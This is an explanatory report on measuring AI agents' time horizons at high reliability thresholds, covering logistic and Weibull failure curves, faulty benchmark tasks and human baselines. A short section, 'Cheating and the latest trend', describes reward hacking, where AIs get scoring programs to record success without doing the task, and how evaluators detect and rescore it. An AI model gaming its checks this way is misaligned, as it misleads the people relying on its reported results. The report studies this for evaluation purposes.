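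The best available estimate of an AI's 80% horizon assumes that every AI has the same slope. For Opus 4.6, that gives roughly 1 hour 36 minutes at 80% and 8 hours 20 minutes at 50%. But a shared slope makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon for every model, so it cannot show whether the two have grown at different speeds. Fitting a separate slope for each model could show this, but each slope is so noisy that a change in the ratio may mean very little.

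The prediction tests don't establish that all AIs have equally steep curves, because a simple model can predict better than a more accurate one when there is too little data to estimate the extra details. The tests compared a common slope with slopes that vary freely from one AI to the next. A model in which the slope declines gradually as AIs improve would need only one extra parameter for all the AIs, and it would be a much better test of whether the two horizons are growing at different speeds.

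The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons evidently depends on the tasks and the method. BRIDGE (2026), a separate statistical framework that relates AI performance to human task times, finds a gap of only about threefold, smaller than the fivefold gap. In METR's formula, a threefold gap corresponds to a slope of about 1.26, compared with 0.86 for a fivefold gap. A threefold gap in one study and a tenfold gap in another therefore don't show that reliability has deteriorated.

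80% horizons probably grew somewhat more slowly than 50% horizons in the year to February 2026, but the difference was probably smaller than the published figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

### Cheating and the latest trend

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than which threshold they choose. AIs sometimes get a scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them.

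For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted. This 24-fold difference at a single threshold is more than twice the disputed gap between thresholds for Opus 4.6. The upper figure is far beyond what the January suite could measure, since none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

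Cheating can also distort the 80% horizon. If an AI cheats on a short task that it could have done honestly, and METR scores the run as a failure, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon falls, as with any other failure on an easy task. A wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could then reflect a greater tendency to cheat, with no change in what the AI can do.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months across METR's old and new tasks, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That interval includes the January estimates of about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, but not the long-run figure of 196 days, or 6.4 months. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had calculated the same pace early in 2026 and expected it to slow that year or the next.

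At that pace, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 8 months after the 50% horizon if the gap between them is fivefold, and about 12 months after if it is tenfold. The dispute over Opus 4.6 is therefore over a difference of about 3.6 months in this delay, provided the gap stays constant.

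## What do models of how agents fail imply for 95% and 99% success?

METR publishes no time horizon above 80% success, so any estimate for 95% or 99% depends on the shape of an assumed success curve. METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. Other researchers have derived curves from assumptions about how an agent might fail partway through a task. For an AI with a 12-hour 50% horizon, plausible curves put the 99% horizon between about 20 seconds and about 10 minutes, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which is closest.

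### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that hasn't yet failed at a task is equally likely to fail in each further minute of it, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. Statisticians call this chance of failure the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have half-lives because their hazard rate is constant, and in Ord's model an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

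With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task, the chance of success is:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

This formula has no slope to adjust, so the ratios between horizons are the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 95% horizon is about 1/14 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

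Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would also explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task by simply doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days'.

The same algebra works with steps in place of minutes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate as ln(success rate) / ln(accuracy per step), assuming that accuracy is constant and any mistake is fatal. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete 69 steps at 50% success, 22 at 80%, 5 at 95% and only 1 at 99%. Halving its error rate, to 99.5% accuracy per step, doubles these numbers to about 138, 44, 10 and 2.

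In this model, the horizons at all success rates therefore have the same doubling time, equal to the time it takes to halve the failure rate per step. That fits the data Ord had, since the doubling times estimated in March 2025 were 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%.

The formula also explains how tiny gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI can do. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up long lists of numbers, looking each one up in a dictionary, and measured how many steps each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If errors were equally likely at every step, those results would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%.

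Ord's model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicted the gap between thresholds less well. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fivefold to tenfold gaps that METR has since published are harder to reconcile with the model, although BRIDGE's threefold gap almost exactly matches its prediction.

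Human results didn't fit a constant failure rate either. The people METR timed succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it stayed above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that pooling people of different ability might have made success appear to fall more slowly with task length.

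### A failure rate that declines with task length

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-rate model that lets the failure rate per minute rise or fall as a task goes on. It adds one number, the shape k:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's original model. With a shape above 1, the failure rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. With a shape below 1 it falls, and at 0.6 the failure rate per minute drops by 24% each time the distance into the task doubles.

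Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model and for people. The shape was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower failure rates, but their shapes were not consistently different from those of smaller ones. Hamilton took this to mean that AI progress had come from making errors rarer throughout a task, and that models had not come to resemble people in becoming much less likely to fail after the early part.

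In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant-rate model was probably wrong. Ord was persuaded because the curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model tested. The better fit alone would not have been convincing, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change improves the forecast for long tasks and worsens it for short ones. For an AI with a 12-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 6% chance of success on a 48-hour task, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 20%. On one-hour tasks, the chance of failure rises from 6% to 14%. The horizon at a given success rate becomes:

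horizon at p = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

At 99% success and a shape of 0.6, this is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 in the original model.

If the shape stays the same as models improve, all the horizons still share a doubling time, but they grow faster than the failure rate shrinks. With a shape of 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout makes every horizon 3.2 times as long. Ord had argued that cutting the failure rate by some factor lengthens every horizon by that same factor, whatever the shape of the curve, but this is true only for a constant failure rate.

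Whether a lower shape is better or worse depends on task length. Given the same 50% horizon, someone with the human shape would do better than an AI on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Taken literally, a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would give people a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds. The fit may be good in the middle of the range, but it isn't credible at that extreme.

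Hamilton's result for Claude Opus 4.5 is also hard to interpret. Ord had expected the model to have a more human shape, because its 50% horizon was impressive but its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, its fitted shape was similar to those of other AIs. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that there might be too little data on any single model to estimate its shape well.

### Errors within a run

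Studies that follow agents step by step often find that they get worse as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older or smaller models on synthetic tasks such as keeping account balances and following a chain of links with a tool. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

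Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. With reasoning turned off, most models were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The researchers then edited the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models did well with a long record when it was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

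These results don't directly show a rising hazard rate, which is the chance that a run that has succeeded so far will fail at the next step. Sinha and colleagues score an update as correct even if the total was already wrong, and Mittal's accuracy figures also seem to include steps after the first error. If a single error is fatal, later errors don't change the success rate. They matter in tasks where an agent could have gone back and repaired the first error. Many real tasks allow such repairs, so the effect may still shorten horizons by making recovery less likely.

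The effect of past errors also depends on the kind of model. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers in the record were wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Almost all leading models now reason this way, so the strongest evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from a type of model that is no longer at the frontier.

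Mittal's results on whole tasks are better evidence of a rising failure rate per step, though they aren't consistent. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step described the fall in success better than a sudden cliff or a straight line. But in the link-following task, some models deteriorated much faster than a constant rate predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps. At a constant rate, it should have succeeded in about 76% of runs with 16 steps, but it succeeded in only 13%.

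Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this more directly by recording the first error in each run. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. If the failure rate had been constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The measured chance was about 50 percentage points below that. A second reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, fell short by 13 points on chains of 96 steps. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a steady failure rate, even if it protects a model from its own earlier mistakes.

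Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The model's failure rate per step returned to that of a short task. In principle, splitting up a long job this way could make it more reliable, but only if someone can check the intermediate result.

### Comparing tasks and following runs

Hamilton's falling failure rate and Zhao's rising one can both be right, because they describe different things. METR's curve compares an AI's success on short tasks with its success on other, longer tasks. It doesn't track an agent's progress within a task, such as whether it gets past the first hour of an eight-hour task. The hours also measure human work, and an AI may not do the parts of a task in the same order or proportions as a person would.

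A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that, at every task length, an AI has a half-life of eight hours on the easy half of tasks and one hour on the hard half. It succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If we treat these results as a single survival curve, 29% of runs fail in the first hour, but only about 10% of the surviving runs fail in each hour from hour four to hour eight. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half, even though the rate is constant within each task.

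Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve is compatible with failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task. In a simulation with constant failure rates and tasks of mixed difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading models.

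The same effect probably explains why Mittal's projected success rates are higher than the average accuracy per step implies. That average was 0.61, which would compound to a success rate of 2% over 8 steps and practically zero over 100, but Mittal projects 42% over 8 steps and 24% over 100. This is likely because the projections average over many models and tasks, and a few combinations with near-perfect accuracy keep succeeding at any length.

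How average success falls with task length also depends heavily on the kinds of work included. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. Average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, then stayed at 52% on longer ones. They conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would imply, but the levelling off on the longest tasks looks more like the opposite. As tasks got longer, scores with partial credit dropped from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

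Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish a failure rate that changes during a task from one that only differs between tasks. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the 50% horizon for two successes in a row should be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the rate rises during a task, the horizon for two successes should be more than half the ordinary one. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that it was about 63% for the typical AI on the enlarged suite, which points to a rising rate. But when the test was limited to tasks whose lengths came from timing people, it couldn't rule out a constant rate for any of the leading models.

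The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a whole one-hour task. Zhao's experiment with chains of calculations shows that this can be false. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were followed by 24 more. The biggest cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens (word fragments). For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by 32 percentage points.

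Zhao tested small models on calculations far simpler than METR's tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But METR records only whether each run succeeded in the end, so its data still can't distinguish an agent that becomes more error-prone during a task from one that finds longer tasks harder from the start.

Hamilton's curve can still describe an AI's success on a randomly chosen task well, but it is weak evidence that an agent that has worked successfully for an hour is less likely to fail in the next one.

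### What the curves give for a 12-hour horizon

The curves in this table all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, close to METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A logistic slope of 0.60 matches METR's fit for that model. A slope of 0.86 is close to the average in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which gives it as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
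|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 52 min | 53 min | 10 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 40 min | 6.5 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 9.4 min | 37 s |
| Logistic, slope 0.86 | 2 h 24 min | 23 min | 3.4 min |
| Logistic, slope 0.60 | 1 h 11 min | 5.3 min | 20 s |

The choice of curve makes no difference at 50% success, but the longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of 3 at 80%, 10 at 95% and 31 at 99%. At 99%, the estimate depends almost entirely on which curve is used.

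When a Weibull curve and a logistic curve are fitted to the same data, the Weibull curve usually has the shorter 99% horizon, and Ord cites a case where it was a twentieth as long. If a Weibull curve matched the last row of the table at both 50% and 80%, its 99% horizon would be 8 seconds instead of 20. The rows for a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a logistic slope of 0.60 can't be used to compare the two types of curve, because those parameters are not equivalent.

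Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves each fitted better for 7 of 14 models, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems a more plausible description of failure, but that argument is weaker if the curve reflects a mixture of tasks. Neither curve allows for the flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Several of the 95% and 99% horizons in the table fall in that range, where a small change in the success rate can change a horizon a lot.

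The disagreement looks smaller when expressed as a delay. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours in 22 months under a constant failure rate and in 40 months under the shallower logistic curve. Ord originally estimated the delay under a constant failure rate at about four years because he used a doubling time of 7 months.

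All five curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an AI fails 2% of even the shortest tasks, perhaps because it misreads some instructions, it has no 99% horizon. Doubling its 50% horizon would not give it one unless those failures also became rarer.

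## Can very high reliability be measured, and do people reach it?

Nobody has measured an AI's 99% horizon, because existing task sets are too small and contain too many faulty tasks. It is also unclear how often people would meet that standard. The people METR tested failed about 5% of tasks lasting up to half a minute and about half of the longer ones, although many of the failures on longer tasks had little to do with how hard the tasks were.

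Demands for a stricter threshold grew in May 2026, when METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours. This was about the longest horizon METR's tasks could reliably measure, and some commentators worried that the model had broken METR's graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% threshold. METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and even more at 95%. He wrote that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

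Marcus is right that there is a lot of room at the 80% threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, and METR has tasks of up to 30 hours. There is probably a lot of room at 95% too, but METR can't measure how much with its tasks. Marcus also points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

### How many tasks a 99% horizon needs

METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. It doesn't show the calculation, but the number matches a standard statistical result. An AI that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, a perfect score on n tasks rules out only failure rates above about 3/n at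 that confidence level.

| Success rate to establish | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Even 300 tasks would often be too few, because an AI that is more than 99% reliable can still fail one of them. An AI with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass all 300 only 22% of the time.

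METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Covering one minute to 16 hours, with one range for each doubling of task length, would take ten ranges and about 3,000 tasks. The shortest tasks in the original suite were 66 that take people up to 30 seconds. Several models scored close to 100% on them, but even a perfect score on 66 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of 4.4%.

Fitting a curve reduces the number of tasks needed, because results at one task length help estimate success at another. This only works if the curve has the right shape at high success rates, and as the previous section showed, plausible curves give very different 99% horizons.

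Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much either. Repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome, so Nguyen and Fithian built a model that gives each run less weight when an AI has attempted the task many times. If every run of a task had the same outcome, 300 runs across 50 tasks would provide only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the true failure rate could still be almost 6% after a perfect score.

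The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's usual setup also adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, so the researchers built a separate web app to time the shortest tasks.

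### What faulty tasks do to a horizon

If 2% of the tasks in a suite are impossible, an AI that never makes a mistake scores 98%, so no AI can reach 99% at any task length and every AI's 99% horizon is zero. METR gives this example to explain why measuring a 99% horizon requires far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. With a fault rate of 0.5%, an AI would need to succeed at 99.5% of the sound tasks to score 99%, because the faulty tasks would account for half of its allowed failures.

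The same faults hardly matter at the 50% threshold. The next table assumes that 2% of tasks at every length are impossible and that the AI otherwise follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.86. The last column shows how far the horizon falls if researchers read it directly from the measured success rates.

| Success threshold | Success rate needed on sound tasks | Fall in the measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
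| 50% | 51.0% | 5% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 12% |
| 90% | 91.8% | 23% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 45% |
| 99% | 101% | no horizon exists |

METR's formula would return a very short 99% horizon instead of zero, because it assumes that success approaches 100% on short enough tasks. That result would still mostly reflect the faulty tasks. Scores alone also can't distinguish an AI that really fails 2% of easy tasks from a perfect AI tested on a suite where 2% of the tasks are faulty.

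Many benchmarks have far more faults than this. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a flaw serious enough to make them unsolvable. The share was 14.1% in coding and 42.2% in safety and alignment. Typical flaws were prompts that left out something the scoring program checked for and tests that rejected correct answers because of their formatting. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two widely used coding benchmarks.

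Some of these flags are probably wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with problems the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. Between 58% and 71% of the findings matched, depending on how strict the comparison was, though the maintainers' list was incomplete. But even if only half of the coding flags were correct, about 7% of the coding tasks would be unsolvable, and no AI could score 95% on the full set. Some of the room for improvement that Marcus sees at 95% may therefore not exist on a typical benchmark.

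METR's tasks probably have fewer flaws, because METR checked that at least one person could complete each of the original ones. That check isn't enough for measuring a 99% horizon, because one person may read an ambiguous instruction as its author intended while others reasonably read it differently. In January 2026 METR changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or easy opportunities for cheating. Unlike ambiguous instructions, easy opportunities for cheating make scores too high.

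### Rare failures outside the sample

Completing 300 tasks without a failure would establish 99% success only on tasks like those 300. Suppose 2% of the requests an AI receives in use are of an unusual kind that it always gets wrong. If the test has no tasks of that kind, the AI can score 100% while its true success rate is 98%. This is why METR asks for highly diverse tasks. Its 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. If an AI's weaknesses affect whole families, a perfect score is closer to 79 independent successes, which would be consistent with a failure rate of 3.7%.

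Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, showed how faulty questions and narrow weaknesses can hide each other. They gave several models the questions from fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already scored very well, then manually checked every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed badly written questions. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three quarters of the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

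None of the 24 models was perfect on the cleaned questions, and some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage had happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems with a prime number as the answer, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A model can therefore average in the high nineties and still get a small group of questions wrong nearly every time.

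These models are almost two years old, and newer ones may have none of these weaknesses. The method is still useful for measuring reliability, but it solves only part of the problem. Most of the cleaned benchmarks have between 150 and 275 questions, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of 1% to 2%. The cleaning also misses any bad question to which every model gives the expected answer.

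Another approach is to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each question would make a model produce an unwanted response, such as instructions for making a dangerous substance. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but they contain more information than a record of whether the model failed on a single try. The researchers converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so extending a line through the ten highest scores in a small test gives an estimate of the worst case in a much larger set.

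Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

This reduces the number of questions needed, but it would be hard to apply to METR's tasks. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific piece of text directly from the model. That calculation doesn't work for an agent that might fail in many ways during an hour of work, and measuring a failure rate of 0.1% by repetition would take thousands of runs per task. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in actual use, so it can't predict failures on kinds of tasks missing from the test.

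### Would a 99% horizon follow the same trend?

METR expects stricter thresholds to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% doubling times are close, at 207 and 204 days in the current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Because both horizons come from one fitted curve, the match is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. If successive AIs kept misreading instructions in 2% of tasks, they would never have a 99% horizon, even if their 50% and 80% horizons grew in parallel for years.

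Results on very short tasks suggest that real AIs have done better than this. On tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, GPT-3.5 succeeded 95% of the time, the first version of GPT-4 98%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both 100%, to the nearest percentage point. So basic failures became rarer while horizons grew, as METR's expectation requires. But we can't tell from 66 tasks in five families whether the 99% horizon kept pace, and METR later recorded Opus 4.6 occasionally failing very easy tasks.

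Some evidence also suggests that the shape of METR's curve can be improved at higher thresholds. Nguyen and Fithian compared models at every threshold, using a curve that can bend where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs. This curve predicted results better than the standard shape at almost every threshold above about 40% success. METR recommends a flexible curve of this sort to anyone who wants to measure higher thresholds and has enough tasks, but says its own suite, before the January enlargement, could support only a couple of extra parameters.

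A similar trend at 99% is a reasonable guess, but METR's 50% and 80% results do not show that the time horizon at 99% reliability has been doubling every few months.

### How often people succeed

People's success rates on METR's tasks fall well short of 99%. METR's own employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, and outside professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. The table compares METR's fitted curve for people with its curve for GPT-5. As in the previous section, the figures at 95% and 99% depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

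| Success rate | Task length for people | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 seconds | about 30 seconds |
| 95% | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 20% | about 18 hours | about 12 hours |

On these figures, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on short tasks and less reliable on long ones. But the comparison is unfair to people. METR paid its testers to spend up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues expected the testers' 50% horizon to be about eight hours, roughly five times what they measured.

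Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to how they ran the tests. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. Under the payment scheme, people could also earn more by guessing quickly or by leaving a hard task for one that was more likely to pay. On the RE-Bench research problems, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours, so roughly half of them would fail by definition.

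The testers also didn't know the projects they worked on. In a small experiment with real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One contractor spent 113 minutes on a problem that a maintainer had solved in 20, and the solution still needed changes before anyone could use it. Familiarity with a project seems to affect reliability as well as speed.

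METR had good reason to leave failed attempts out of its task lengths, since a contractor who fails out of boredom reveals little about how hard a task is. That reason doesn't fully apply to measuring how reliable people are, because employees also get interrupted, take on work they aren't qualified for and give up. METR's data probably understate what a competent, motivated person can do, but excluding all of these failures would overstate how reliable employees are in practice.

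### Using people as the threshold

An analysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026 replaced the fixed success threshold with METR's curve of human success rates by task length. It defined an AI's horizon as the task length up to which the AI succeeds more often than people do. The argument is that "human-level" AI shouldn't have to meet a standard that people don't meet. METR's curve, extrapolated far beyond its data, implies that people succeed at only 3% of month-long tasks. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers use the same principle.

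The horizon is the point where the two curves cross:

log₂(horizon in minutes) = (a for the AI − a for people) / (b for the AI − b for people)

Here a is the natural logarithm of the odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much that logarithm falls each time the task doubles in length. For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39, while for GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58. GPT-5 therefore succeeds more often than METR's testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, almost twice its 50% horizon.

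Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about every 7 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Progress looks faster partly because the success rate an AI has to match falls as its horizon grows. To match people on 8-minute tasks, an AI has to succeed 80% of the time. At GPT-5's horizon, where its success curve crosses the human one, the required rate is only about 35%, and at the 440-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, it is below 30%.

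The measure also becomes unstable when an AI's slope approaches the human one, because the bottom of the fraction approaches zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as people's, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the analysis, that number should not be taken literally. Its slopes also predate METR's March 2026 correction of its fitting mistake, and for a model this close to the human slope, even a small correction could change the horizon enormously.

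Changing the assumed reliability of people has just as large an effect. METR's curve implies that people succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at half of them, Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to about 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is then slightly ahead, at 39 minutes, so the choice of human baseline also changes which model ranks higher.

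The analysis also projected when AIs would outperform people at every task length. That date was less sensitive, moving from around mid-2026 to late 2026 or 2027 when people were assumed to be more reliable. But the projection requires a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, and the evidence for such a curve depended heavily on which models the analysis included. The comparison with people gives reason to doubt that 99% is an obvious minimum, but METR's human data can't support a precise horizon or growth rate.

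### What a better human baseline would need

To measure human reliability, researchers would have to recruit people with the right expertise, give them time to learn the project, and pay them in a way that doesn't reward giving up. They would need to count every attempt and record the reason for each failure, so that others could decide which failures to include. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. A larger and more varied group would help, especially if researchers assigned qualified people to tasks at random, so that the stronger ones didn't end up with the harder tasks.

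People and AIs would also need the same tasks, instructions, tools and chances to check their work. Faulty tasks would then distort the comparison less, because an impossible task counts against both. Researchers would still need about 2,300 independent attempts by people and as many by the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 99% and a 98% success rate at the usual 5% significance level.

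This is hardly practical for long tasks. Even 300 attempts at eight-hour tasks would take up to 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human testing in METR's original study. But 300 attempts at five-minute tasks would take only 25 hours, and 2,300 would take about 190. Recent AIs probably have 99% horizons in this shorter range, so the main obstacle to measuring them is writing enough varied tasks without faults.

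## Does reliability improve more slowly than peak ability?

In the best-known study, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, but a good part of the difference comes from how the study scores reliability. Some narrower claims have stronger support. AI agents often fail at tasks they have completed before, and equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how often this happens. On open-ended tasks, agents have also made little progress at recognising which of their results are wrong. Results from later in 2026 are mixed, and on one benchmark reliability rose faster than accuracy.

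### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is never enough to certify a system. They measured reliability with twelve metrics across four dimensions, scoring each metric from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
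|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
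| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with no violation, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is the closest of these to the run-to-run variation discussed earlier:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of a task. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

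A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding its mistakes. The Brier score, which combines both properties, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

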